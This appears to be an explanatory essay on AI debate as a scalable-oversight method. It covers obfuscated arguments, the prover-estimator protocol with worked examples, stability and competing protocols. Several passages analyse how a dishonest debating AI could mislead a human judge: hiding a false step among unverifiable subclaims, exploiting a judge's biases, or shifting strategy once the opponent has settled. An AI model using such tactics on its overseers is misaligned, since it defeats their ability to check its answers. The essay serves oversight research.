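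A reader of their post suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the expert's reasons may be hard to defend if they come from experience with many physics problems, as in the dispute over energy and forces. Another reader suggested that both sides write out their full arguments beforehand and quote from each other's. This works only for arguments short enough to write out, and for those, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step without any debate.

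This undermines much of debate's theoretical promise. Debaters with unlimited computing power could guide a judge through astronomically long arguments, but Barnes and Christiano conclude that when computing power is limited, one can essentially trust only what the debaters could have proved in full with the computation they have. They make an exception for arguments robust enough to survive a few flaws. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still describes obfuscated arguments as a problem under active research. The prover-estimator protocol is one attempt to solve it.

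### Honest arguments are long too

If honest debaters never needed long arguments in which every step has to hold, a judge could still reject all of them. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison. Each had around 30 claims, with less than half of the argument tree expanded. In one, they thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on a certain claim, and would have to restructure that part of the argument around all the forces acting on an iceberg.

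The debaters also disagreed very little about any single leaf. At most, the honest debater gave it a probability of about 100% and the dishonest debater gave it 96%. A judge who is 97% sure of such a leaf is closer to the dishonest debater, even though the leaf is true. To favour the honest debater, the judge often needs to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

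Even 99% is not much when every step has to be right. If 30 steps are independent and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

If a judge is 99% sure of each step in a 60-step argument, and the steps are independent, the judge should be only 55% sure that every step is correct. To make the judge 95% sure of a 30-step conclusion, a debater has to make the judge about 99.8% sure of each step.

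A judge who accepts that each of the 30 steps is 99% probable still has to know how the possible errors are related before drawing a conclusion. If the steps are either all right or all wrong, for instance because they all rely on the same textbook, the conclusion can also be 99% probable. If no two steps could be wrong at once, it is only 70% probable.

A small bias in the judge's probabilities can grow into a large error over many steps. If a judge should be 98% sure of each of 30 independent steps but is 99% sure, the judge will be 74% sure that all of them hold, when the right figure is 55%. An error of one percentage point is hard to notice in any single step.

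### When splitting an estimate helps

Psychologists and forecasters have studied a related question, whether people estimate an unknown quantity better by breaking it into parts. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave 280 people problems from a set of ten, such as estimating how many car accidents happen in the United States each year. Some guessed the answer directly, while others estimated several components and multiplied them together.

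Splitting helped a great deal when the answer was a very large number that people had little feeling for, and it improved accuracy on five of the six such problems. Direct guesses about car accidents were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and the split estimates by a factor of 1.9. For the world's annual wheat harvest in bushels, the error fell from a factor of 46 to a factor of 7.

Splitting the problem into parts made estimates worse on three of the four problems with small answers. People who directly guessed how many Argentines immigrate to the United States each year were wrong by a factor of 4.9, while those who split the problem were wrong by a factor of 47. One component was the population of the United States, which people did not know well. For this problem, estimates of the components varied as much as the direct guesses did, and the errors in those estimates were not independent.

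MacGregor and Armstrong name three conditions for splitting an estimate into parts to succeed. The whole should be hard to estimate, the parts should be easier, and the errors in the parts should not all be in the same direction. If one factor is 20% too high and another 20% too low, their product is only 4% too low. If both are 20% too high, the product is 44% too high. People in the experiment also overestimated their accuracy. Those who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but 11% did. Those who split the problems expected 33%, but 9% did.

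The results are better when the parts combine as a weighted average. Suppose a judge isn't sure whether a drug works, and considers separately how probable that is if the proposed biological mechanism is real and if it isn't:

P(works) = P(real) × P(works | real) + P(not real) × P(works | not real)

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived an expression for the random error in estimates of this general type from the characteristics of the component estimates. A simple calculation shows why those characteristics matter. Suppose each of the three estimates has a typical error of 10 percentage points, independent of the others, and the mechanism has a 50% chance of being real. If the drug has a 70% chance of working with the mechanism and 30% without it, the combined estimate has a typical error of about 8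 points, which is better than a direct guess with an error of 10. If those chances are 90% and 10%, the typical error is nearly 11 points, which is worse than the direct guess. So splitting the argument stops helping when the conclusion depends almost entirely on one uncertain question.

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* compared split estimates of this kind with direct ones in two experiments with graduate business students, using 32 general-knowledge questions. The split estimates were more accurate, and they varied less when the students answered the questionnaire again.

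These findings support decomposition under conditions that a debate may not meet. In the experiments, researchers with no stake in the answer chose the components, whereas in a debate they are chosen by someone who wants to win. An obfuscated argument is built from subclaims that nobody can assess better than chance, so the parts may be no easier to judge than the whole.

### Knowledge without a short argument

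Even a very good debater may not be able to find a better decomposition that is short enough to use. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) accepts that an AI system's reasoning is a computation, which a person with enough time could in principle carry out in small steps, but points out that the human version may be far too long.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system answers a question in 1,000 steps that only another AI system can follow, and that each of those expands into 1,000 smaller steps that a person can check. The full argument for a person has a million steps. In a two-stage debate between two AI systems, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps and Bob picks one he thinks is wrong. Alice expands only that step, Bob picks again, and the judge checks a single small step. Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million, but this works only if Bob can recognise the wrong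 step in the first list. If Alice fills that list with claims about questions that neither system can answer, and exactly one claim is wrong, Bob may have to check all million small steps to find it.

The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the type of problem she relies on. He would give her a related problem whose answer he already knows. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes and ask her to factor the product. This works only in some cases.

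Barnes and Christiano say the difficulty arises because an expert's reasons and a layperson's argument are structured differently. Without the expert's concepts, the argument becomes long and unfamiliar, and the expert may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it. Even an honest debater may have to present an argument quite unlike the reasoning that led them to the answer. In other cases, the expert could find any mistake in the long version but has no way to convince the judge that they could.

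*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) lists linguistic knowledge, honed expert intuition and know-how about specialised tasks as possible examples of knowledge that has no simple explanation. A native speaker can often hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses such cases under "Inferences without succinct justification" and notes that the reason for an AI system's action may lie in statistical correlations across a large dataset. Similarly, Alice may have a good estimate of how often useless drugs produce favourable studies without being able to list the cases behind it.

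### Learning from the judge's verdicts

Debaters who can't explain what they know may still be able to learn to give right answers from a long series of verdicts. Lechner and colleagues analyse when this is possible. In their model, questions arrive one after another. One debater proposes a yes-or-no answer, the opponent responds, and the judge gives a verdict on the exchange. The debaters never see the right answers. They start with a set of ways the judge might respond to arguments, and know only that the real one is among them.

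Lechner and colleagues define the *debate learning dimension*. Roughly, it is the largest number of mistakes that a hostile environment could force on the debaters by choosing the questions and verdicts, as long as some judge in the set could have given all those verdicts. They prove that debaters who cooperate and don't choose at random can learn with a finite number of mistakes exactly when this dimension is finite. When it is finite, the best such strategy makes at most that many mistakes.

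Opposed debaters can do much worse. In one example, the same question comes up in every round, and the proposer has two arguments to choose from. After the first, the judge always gives the right answer. After the second, the judge repeats whatever the opponent says. Suppose the opponent only tries to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case. In the worst case it loses every round whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer one strategy to another and may just agree with the proposer. One time in four, the proposer begins with the wrong answer and the second argument. It then wins every round and never changes its answer, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, however long the training lasts.

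The problem disappears if the training compares the opponent's losses with those it couldn't have avoided, a measure called regret. An opponent that always contests the answer does best by this measure, and the expected number of mistakes over the whole run is at most 1.5. But in another example, where only one yes-or-no fact about the right answers is unknown, opposed debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

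Wrong verdicts can multiply the number of mistakes, so they can also do more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning. There, the learner sees the right answer after each guess, and *k* wrong labels add only a little more than *k* mistakes in the long run. Judges presumably make most of their errors on claims whose support they can't inspect, and those are the claims that debaters would most need to learn about from verdicts. The theorems are about the number of mistakes, not computing time, so they don't settle whether a real system could find the best strategy.

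### Learning the prior

Barnes and Christiano thought that supervising knowledge of this kind might need imitative generalization, the search for a written hypothesis that Barnes described to Filan. Barnes explains it with an example about dog breeds in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). In a set of labelled photographs, every husky is on snow, and the people labelling new photographs don't know the breeds. A neural network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky". This rule fits the labelled photographs as well as the correct rule does, but fails on a husky standing on grass.

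The method instead searches for written instructions, *z*, that maximise

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before looking at the data. The sum, over all the photographs *x*ᵢ and their labels *y*ᵢ, measures how well a person following the instructions would predict the labels. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" scores higher than the rule about white pixels because people find it more plausible. Nobody can rate millions of candidates, so models learn to imitate people's ratings, and the search uses these models. People then label a sample of the new photographs with the winning instructions, and another model learns to label the rest as they would.

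For the drug dispute, the instructions might state how often useless drugs get favourable studies, and Alice and Bob could look this up. But Barnes called the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", mainly because nobody knew what form the instructions should take. Some knowledge is hard to convey in text. For example, a blind person labelling photographs from written instructions would have to work out each label by calculating pixel by pixel.

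Barnes therefore considered using a neural network with labels for what its parts detect, such as floppy ears or a fluffy coat. The blind person could read which detectors respond to a picture. People would also judge whether the labels fit the network's structure. If a part labelled "husky" responded to snow and not to ears or fur, they would find the combination implausible.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* recounts that Christiano later gave up his early idea of an enormous body of knowledge that a second model would read out piece by piece. He came to think that the hypothesis would have to mirror the structure of the network that had learned from the data. In 2022, Irving likewise thought that the hypothesis would probably be a set of network weights. In that case, the notes suggest, imitative generalization may become a form of interpretability research, which tries to work out what a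 trained network has learned by examining its internals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions the method in one sentence, in a list of alternatives to improving human oversight, and cites only the original proposals from 2020 and 2021.

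## Prover-estimator debate, step by step

In earlier forms of debate, a debater who faced an obfuscated argument had to attack a particular step, even if he had no idea which step was false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that he can state what he knows, for example that exactly one of ten steps is false and that all ten are equally likely to be the false one. He loses points only if his opponent can tell in which direction his probabilities are wrong. The researchers published the protocol in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026.

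### The rules

Alice, the *prover*, answers a yes-or-no question and defends her answer by breaking it into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives probabilities. Bob loses every point that Alice gains.

Two numbers set the stakes. The depth *d* is how many times Alice breaks up a claim before the judge rules. The stability ρ limits how much errors can grow between the subclaims and the claim they support. If every subclaim's probability is within 5 percentage points of the truth, the claim's probability is within ρ times 5 points. The corrected version of the debate then runs as follows:

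1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. A random draw comes out "yes" with the probability that Bob stated. If it matches Alice's answer, she gets 1/ρ^(d+1) points.
3. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
4. Bob gives a joint distribution over the answers, which means a probability for every possible pattern of true and false among the *q* subclaims.
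5. A random draw picks one of these patterns, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the larger claim, 1 for true or 0 for false. If Alice called Bob's earlier estimate too low, she gets (verdict − estimate)/ρ^k points, where *k* is the number of decompositions left, counting this one. If she called it too high, she gets the same amount with the sign reversed. If she called it about right, she gets nothing.
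6. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's probability for that subclaim becomes the estimate in dispute, and they return to step 3 with stakes ρ times as high.
7. After *d* decompositions, Alice again says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right, and the judge rules on the last subclaim. The points work as in step 5, with the judge's ruling as the verdict and *k* equal to 0.

Step 5 tests whether Bob is consistent. If he gave a claim 30%, his patterns should make it true 30% of the time. If they do, Alice gains nothing on average, whichever direction she names. If his patterns make it true 80% of the time, she gains if she said 30% was too low. The judge's only task in the debate is to rule on a single leaf claim.

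### When the prover is right

Suppose Alice claims that a majority of the thirty drug studies were favourable, and twenty of them were. The claim would be false if five of those twenty, a quarter of them, were unfavourable instead, so ρ = 4. Alice breaks the claim up once, into one subclaim per study, so *d* = 1. The stakes are 1/16 for the opening draw, 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the judge's ruling.

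An honest Bob says 100% and gives every study its true result. The opening draw always matches Alice's answer, so he concedes 1/16, and she can't gain anything more.

Now suppose Bob says 50% at the start and then tells the truth about the studies. The opening draw matches Alice's answer half the time, so he concedes 1/32 on average. But she has called his 50% too low, and his own patterns make the majority certain, so he concedes another 1/4 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/8 on the consistency check. The total is 5/32, two and a half times what he would have conceded by being honest from the start.

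He could also try to hide the lie by spreading it over the studies. Half of his patterns match the true results, and the other half show five of the twenty favourable studies, picked at random, as unfavourable. The majority holds in 50% of his patterns, which is consistent with what he said at the start. But he gives each favourable study only an 87.5% probability of being favourable. Alice picks one and calls the estimate too low, the judge looks up the study, and Bob loses 1/8.

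| What Bob does | Opening draw | Consistency check | Judge's ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Says 50%, then tells the truth | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0 | 5/32 |
| Says 50%, then spreads the lie | 1/32 | 0 | 1/8 | 5/32 |

The two lies carry the same penalty because the stakes grow by a factor of ρ. With ρ = 4, Bob can dilute an error of 50 points at the top into errors of 12.5 points on the studies, but each point of error is then penalized four times as heavily. If the judge's ruling counted for only 1/4, like the consistency check, the penalty for the diluted lie would be 1/32 + 1/32 = 1/16, no more than the penalty for honesty.

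The same reasoning works at any depth. Let e(k) be the error of the estimate in dispute when *k* decompositions remain, and suppose Alice always disputes the subclaim with the largest error. Stability means that Bob's patterns put the larger claim within ρ × e(k−1) of the truth. So the consistency check gives Alice, on average, at least

[e(k) − ρ × e(k−1)] / ρ^k = e(k)/ρ^k − e(k−1)/ρ^(k−1)

In the sum over rounds, the second term of each round cancels the first term of the next, leaving e(d)/ρ^d − e(0). The judge's ruling adds e(0), and the opening draw adds [1 − e(d)]/ρ^(d+1). The total is smallest when e(d) is 0, meaning Bob starts with the truth, and is then 1/ρ^(d+1).

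### When nobody can find the flaw

Now suppose Alice's answer is wrong. She defends it with ten subclaims that must all be true for the answer to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob can tell which. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but the programmer may not know where they are either.

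Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it 0%, and Alice gets nothing from the opening draw. He then gives a probability of 1/10 to each of the ten patterns with exactly one false subclaim. The conclusion is false in all of them, so he passes the consistency check. These probabilities give each individual subclaim a 90% chance of being true.

Alice has to pick one subclaim and bet on the direction of Bob's error. If she calls 90% too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false:

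0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If she calls it too high, she also breaks even. Her lie earns her nothing on average, even if Bob doesn't find the flaw. A right answer with a stable argument would have earned her 1/16.

He needed the joint distribution. If he could only give each subclaim an independent probability of 90%, all ten would be true 35% of the time, which contradicts the 0% he gave the conclusion. Alice could then say the 0% is too low and gain 0.35/4, or about 0.09.

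Lying is the worse strategy for Alice, but this shows only in the average over many debates. In nine debates out of ten, a lying Alice who calls the estimate too low gains 0.1, more than the 1/16 an honest Alice can count on.

An honest Alice may also lose out if her argument is unstable. Suppose her answer is right but depends on twenty steps all being true, which they are. Bob can give the conclusion 0% and each step 95%, as if one unknown step were false. When the judge confirms a step, he loses 1/20, less than the 1/16 he would have conceded by telling the truth. Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano first used to describe the problem. She and Christiano wanted to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she pointed out that one can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be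 obfuscated.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main result, Theorem 6.1, has two parts. The first is *completeness*, the guarantee that an honest debater with a correct answer can win. If the right answer has a stable decomposition at every level, and Alice can answer all the subclaims in it, then she has a strategy for which

average points for Alice ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does. The average is over the random draws within the debate, so the guarantee holds for each such question separately.

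Alice must be able to answer her own subclaims because otherwise, as Irving noted in the comments on the post, one could use algebra to restate a problem so that it always has plenty of independent evidence. That would make the problem stable, but perhaps nobody could evaluate the evidence.

*Soundness* is the guarantee that a debater with a wrong answer doesn't profit from it. For every strategy Alice might adopt, there is a strategy for Bob, not too much more expensive to run than hers, such that

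average points for Alice ≤ P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

This average is also over the questions, which come from a fixed distribution. The margin η is small, and Bob can shrink it by using more computation. This half of the theorem doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest Alice can't benefit from making an unstable argument, although an honest Alice can lose her reward by making one.

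Together the two parts limit how often Alice will give a wrong answer. In the example with ρ = 4 and *d* = 1, she can earn 1/16 per question by always being right, if all the questions have stable arguments. If she is wrong on 5% of them, she can earn at most 0.95/16 + η. Without η, that is 0.05/16 = 1/320 less than she earns by always being right, so η has to be below 1/320 to ensure that wrong answers lower her earnings.

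Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can use Alice's average score to check whether training has worked. If η is 1/320 and Alice averages 0.06 points, she must be right on at least 91% of the questions. If her average is much lower, her answers may be wrong or her arguments unstable. This check works only if Bob is playing well, since Alice can also score highly against a poor estimator.

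### Estimates that the prover can't tell from the truth

The proof of soundness relies on an idea from the study of risk scores. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked what it means for an algorithm to assign a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years. Whether that patient survives can be observed only once, and there may be no other patient with exactly the same records. The researchers suggested judging the algorithm by whether anyone could use the outcomes to refute its predictions.

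Imagine a medical board that receives patients' files. Some come with the patient's real outcome, and others with an outcome drawn at random from the algorithm's stated probability. The predictions are *outcome indistinguishable* if no test in some class can tell these apart by more than a small margin ε:

| P(test accepts a file with its real outcome) − P(test accepts a file with a drawn outcome) | ≤ ε

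Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell which patients are which. Then an estimate of a 50% chance of survival for every patient passes every feasible test, even though each patient's true chance is either 0% or 100%.

Bob's estimates for the ten subclaims are of this kind. Here a "file" is a question together with Alice's list of subclaims, the real outcomes are the correct truth values, and the tests are short procedures that can call on Alice's strategy. If she could predict, on average, whether Bob's estimates were too high or too low, her predictions would be a test that distinguishes his estimates from the truth. So if no such test succeeds by more than a small margin, she can't gain more than about that margin in any round.

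This also relates to *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. Dwork and colleagues proved that when the tests have access to the predictions, outcome indistinguishability is essentially equivalent to calibration within many subgroups at once. Of the subclaims to which Bob gives 90%, about 90% must be true, both overall and within every group that Alice can pick out, such as subclaims about chemistry or those with long proofs.

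To show that a Bob of limited size can do this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who considers all patterns equally likely. If one of the tests can tell his patterns from the true ones, they adjust his probabilities to make that test less successful. They repeat this until no test succeeds, and show that a limited number of adjustments is enough. But every adjustment requires the correct answers to the subclaims, which nobody has. The procedure therefore proves that a good Bob exists but doesn't give developers a way to build him, so training would have to find him by other means.

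### What the estimator has to compute

The size of the Bob in the proof is

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²)

where *n* is the length of the question in bits. The formula counts elementary operations, and each can include a call to Alice's strategy. The *d*²/η² appears because Bob's errors add up over the rounds, so he needs more precise estimates in longer debates. The exponential factor appears because he keeps a separate probability for every pattern of answers, and *q* subclaims have 2^q patterns.

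With three subclaims, one round and η = 1/320, the formula gives about 160 million times *n*, ignoring the constant factor in the O. With ten subclaims it gives about 10^15 times *n*. With thirty, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10^27. Bob didn't need the construction for the thirty drug studies because he knew their results. The theorem would be of little use if Alice could list thirty subclaims that nobody can check, so she has to break claims into only a few parts at a time.

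The formula gives an upper limit, and a trained network might do as well with far less. In a discussion of the post, Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether she was doubtful because the theorem's guarantee of a small enough Bob is too weak to matter in practice. The proof does not establish whether it is too weak for a real system.

### Equal knowledge and moving first

Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. When a reader of the post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as they would if they were copies of one model. This assumption matters a lot in the example with ten subclaims. If Alice knows which one is false, she can pick any other, call Bob's 90% too low, and gain 0.1 every time, which is more than she would be sure of earning by giving the right answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026),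 in *How to Avoid Debate*, criticise debate in general for assuming that the two systems have equal abilities, and work on protocols with a single prover instead. One of their approaches also needs an argument that survives a few wrong rulings.

Alice can gain the same 0.1 if she changes her habits after Bob has settled on his estimates. Suppose she has always placed the false subclaim at random, and Bob has learned to give each subclaim 90%. If she starts putting the false one first every time, she can bet on the other nine until he notices. The theorem rules this out by making Alice commit to a strategy before Bob chooses his. Game theorists call the outcome a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader chooses her best strategy given that the follower will respond as well as possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend imitating this order in training by updating Bob several times for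 each update of Alice.

Li and colleagues consider this guarantee much weaker than one would like, because Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. In their own protocol, Alice states whether each subclaim is true, and Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is less stable than ρ. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the rule and Alice's answers, and the debate continues with it. If Alice's original answer is wrong, the judge catches a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does.

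With ρ = 4 and one decomposition, that chance is 1 in 4, and sixteen repetitions raise it to 99%. With five decompositions it is 1 in 1,024. Many more repetitions are then needed, but Li and colleagues prove that no protocol for these problems can do substantially better if it can access human judgment only by asking the judge questions. The protocol's advantage is that its guarantee holds for each individual question, and Bob can use the same strategy against every Alice. This makes it better suited to a single important decision, where a good average over other questions isn't enough.

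### The correction of 2026

In the 2025 version, Bob went through the subclaims in order and gave each a probability conditional on the answers already drawn for the earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also defined stability using these conditional probabilities. The corrected version instead uses *marginal* probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim without conditioning on the answers to the others.

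The twenty favourable drug studies show why stability depends on this choice. Suppose Bob gives each of them a 90% chance of being favourable and gets the other ten right. If his errors are independent, he makes the five or more needed to overturn the majority only about 4% of the time. The old definition required every conditional probability to be nearly right, so it considered only errors that were close to independent. But Bob can also group his errors, showing five randomly chosen favourable studies as unfavourable 40% of the time and making no errors the rest of the time. Each study still has a 90% marginal probability of being favourable, but the majority now fails 40% of the time. That is four times the error on each study, exactly what ρ = 4 allows under the new definition.

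In the example with ten obfuscated subclaims, Alice can profit from a wrong answer if a conditional probability carries over to the next round. Suppose the random draw makes the first nine subclaims true. Exactly one of the ten is false, so Bob has to give the tenth a probability of 0. But the draw gives no information about the world, so the tenth subclaim still has a 90% chance of being true. Under the old rules, Alice could then pick it, call the 0% too low and gain 0.9 on average. If she always picks the subclaim that the draw made false and calls its probability too low, she earns about 0.19 per debate with a wrong answer. Under the corrected rules, the estimate in dispute is 90% whatever the draw, and she earns nothing.

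The correction increases the theorem's bound on Bob's size by replacing a factor of 2^(2q) with 2^(3q), which is about a thousand times larger for ten subclaims.

### Probabilities of true-or-false claims

Every probability in this protocol is an estimate of a value that is either 0 or 1. Each subclaim has a correct answer, and the judge says yes or no when asked about a leaf claim. Bob says 90% because he doesn't know the answer, and with more computing power he might be able to replace the 90% with 0% or 100%. Prover-estimator debate uses estimates to cope with hard subclaims. The problems themselves don't require them, since Li and colleagues' protocol handles the same class of problems without asking anyone to state a probability.

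The dispute about whether the drug works has a different form, because Alice and Bob disagree about a frequency. Alice says a useless drug gets a favourable result 20% of the time, and Bob says 55%. To use the protocol, they have to turn this into a yes-or-no question, such as "Do useless drugs get favourable results in fewer than half of their studies?" That question has an answer, and if the records exist, Alice could break it into subclaims about drugs that later proved useless.

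With the prior of 20% and the other figures from before, the drug would have a 51% chance of working if a useless drug had a 50% success rate. So a "yes" means that the drug probably works, and a "no" means that its chance is at best about even. But "yes" covers everything from 51% to near certainty. To narrow this down, the debaters would have to ask about other thresholds, each with its own debate. They would also have to agree that the success rate of useless drugs in general is the right figure for this one.

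They could instead ask the judge directly whether the studies make it probable that the drug works. Suppose the evidence supports 70%, and the judge says "yes" to anything more probable than not. If Bob reports 70%, Alice calls it too low, the judge says "yes", and Bob loses 0.3. Bob does best by reporting 100%, because the points depend on the judge's answer, not on the strength of the evidence. For the debate to reflect the 70%, the question has to include a number, such as "Is the probability at least 65%?", and the judge has to be able to answer it.

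The protocol also treats the judge's mistakes as truth. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined a judge who finds every pleasant-sounding claim probable. Alice could write subclaims to suit this bias, and Bob would lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving replied that systematic bias can make the result unsafe even if one follows every branch of the argument, though some protocols may withstand certain kinds of error.

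An earlier protocol, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), does let the judge check a probability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets out its rules. In this protocol, the answer to each step can vary at random, as it might if a different person answered each time. Alice states the probability of a "yes" at each step. Both debaters then contribute to a random number that decides which answer the debate continues with, so Alice can't choose the random outcome to suit herself. If Bob objects to one of her probabilities, the judge asks for the answer to that step many times and compares the share of yeses with her figure.

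The number of repetitions depends on K, which is how strongly changes in the steps can affect the final result. If K is 1, the formula requires about 20 million answers to the disputed step, and Alice loses if her figure is off by 1/600 or more. The verifier has still measured only how often people say yes. For example, if every doctor thinks the drug has a 70% chance of working and therefore answers "yes" when asked whether it works, the measured probability is 100%.

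## Stability and independent evidence

An honest prover in prover-estimator debate can count on her reward only if her argument is stable. Anyone who knows the rule and the answers to the subclaims can calculate how stable an argument is. It is harder to determine how often honest arguments are stable. The usual way to make them stable depends on independent evidence.

### Measuring stability

A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if errors of up to ε in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims can shift the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε, even if he chooses which errors occur together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest such ρ equals the *fractional block sensitivity* of the rule, a measure that complexity theorists use to study how many entries of an untrusted proof a verifier must check.

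A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing all their answers reverses the conclusion. For example, if a majority vote of 99 studies decides the conclusion and 66 are favourable, any 17 of the favourable studies form a sensitive block, because reversing them leaves 49 favourable, one short of a majority.

The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that the sensitive blocks can have when each block's weight is at least zero and the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1. Finding this maximum is a linear program. The weights describe how Bob divides his errors among the blocks, and the cap of 1 limits how often he can be wrong about any one study.

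Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value, and here the dual is easier to solve by hand. It puts weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks, and finds the smallest total weight that gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 favourable studies achieves this, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

| Rule and answers | Smallest change that reverses the conclusion | ρ |
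|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 66 true | Any 17 of the 66 | 66/17 ≈ 3.9 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 true | Any one of the 50 | 50 |
| All *q* subclaims must be true, and they are | Any one of them | *q* |
| Only one subclaim matters | That one | 1 |

With a majority vote, ρ depends much more on the margin than on the number of studies. If 660 of 990 studies are favourable, ρ is 4, almost the same as for 66 of 99. If 60% of a large number of studies are favourable, ρ is about 6. Even if the vote is unanimous, ρ is about 2.

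In the last row of the table, the argument rests on a single subclaim. This makes it fragile in the ordinary sense, but Bob can't hide an error in it, because to be wrong about the conclusion he has to be equally wrong about that subclaim. The two sides of a question can also differ in stability. For example, ρ is 30 if Alice claims that all thirty steps of a proof are correct, but 1 if she claims that the proof fails because step 7 is false.

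### What depth does to stability

Errors can grow by a factor of ρ at every level. Over five levels, that is a factor of 4⁵, about a thousand, when ρ = 4, and 50⁵, about 312 million, when ρ = 50. A tree in which every claim has 99 subclaims has about 9.5 billion leaves after five levels. An argument with wide margins therefore reduces the search much more than one with margins of a single study.

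Alice can't avoid this by taking smaller steps. Suppose her argument has 1,024 steps that must all be right. If she lists them all at once, ρ is 1,024. If she repeatedly halves the list instead, ρ is only 2 at each level, but she needs ten levels, and 2¹⁰ is also 1,024.

### Choosing a subclaim by weight

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that uses these weights directly. Bob solves the dual program for Alice's rule and her answers. If the total weight is more than the agreed limit, he has shown that her argument is too unstable, and he wins at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

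If Alice's answer to the main claim is wrong, correcting all her wrong answers to the subclaims would reverse her conclusion, so those wrong answers form a sensitive block. Every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer. For example, if she says that 66 of 99 studies are favourable when there is no favourable majority, at least 17 of those 66 answers are wrong, and Bob has at least about a 26% chance of picking one. The same reasoning applies at each level, so his overall chance of catching the lie is at least 1/ρ^d.

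Bob can reject Alice's answer without knowing which study she misreported. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss in a series of repeated debates is enough. With five levels, a 95% chance of catching a lie takes about 3,070 repetitions when ρ = 4 and over 900 million when ρ = 50.

This relies on a judge who makes no mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of the true leaf claims, an honest Alice loses about 31 of those 3,070 debates. A dishonest Alice who hides her lie as well as the rules allow loses about 34, so the judge could hardly tell the two apart.

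To prove that no protocol can do much better, Li and colleagues treat the judge as a black box that only answers questions. They consider an argument whose ρ is at least a given value at each of *d* levels. For any plan that asks *m* questions about its leaves, there is a set of leaves where changing the judge's answers would reverse the right conclusion, but which the plan reaches with a probability of at most *m*/ρ^d. Someone following the plan would therefore usually see no difference between the original answers and the changed ones. To be right 95% of the time in both situations, they have to ask at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions, which is 922 for ρ = 4 and five levels.

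The proof treats Bob and the judge as one checker who learns about the leaves only by asking. It therefore doesn't cover a Bob who already knows where the error is, like the debater who could count the primes in each half of a range. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could make better use of what Bob knows. Looking inside the black box could also avoid the bound, but they consider this implausible for human judgment, since one would have to read the code that produces the judgment.

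### Checking a single prover

Chen and colleagues found that a similar kind of robustness makes the second debater unnecessary. In one of their protocols, the prover writes down every question for the judge that her argument relies on, along with the answers, and publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list so that she can't change it later. She then proves cryptographically that her conclusion follows from the list. The verifier asks to see a few random entries and checks them with the judge. If changing any fraction ε of the answers would not change the conclusion, the verifier needs only about 1/ε checks.

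In the example with 99 studies, if the majority Alice claims is false, at least 17 of her entries are wrong, so a random check finds a wrong one at least 17% of the time. Bob's weights raise this to 26% because he ignores the 33 studies that Alice calls unfavourable. The difference is much larger if only one subclaim matters, because Bob always picks that subclaim, while a random check finds it one time in 99.

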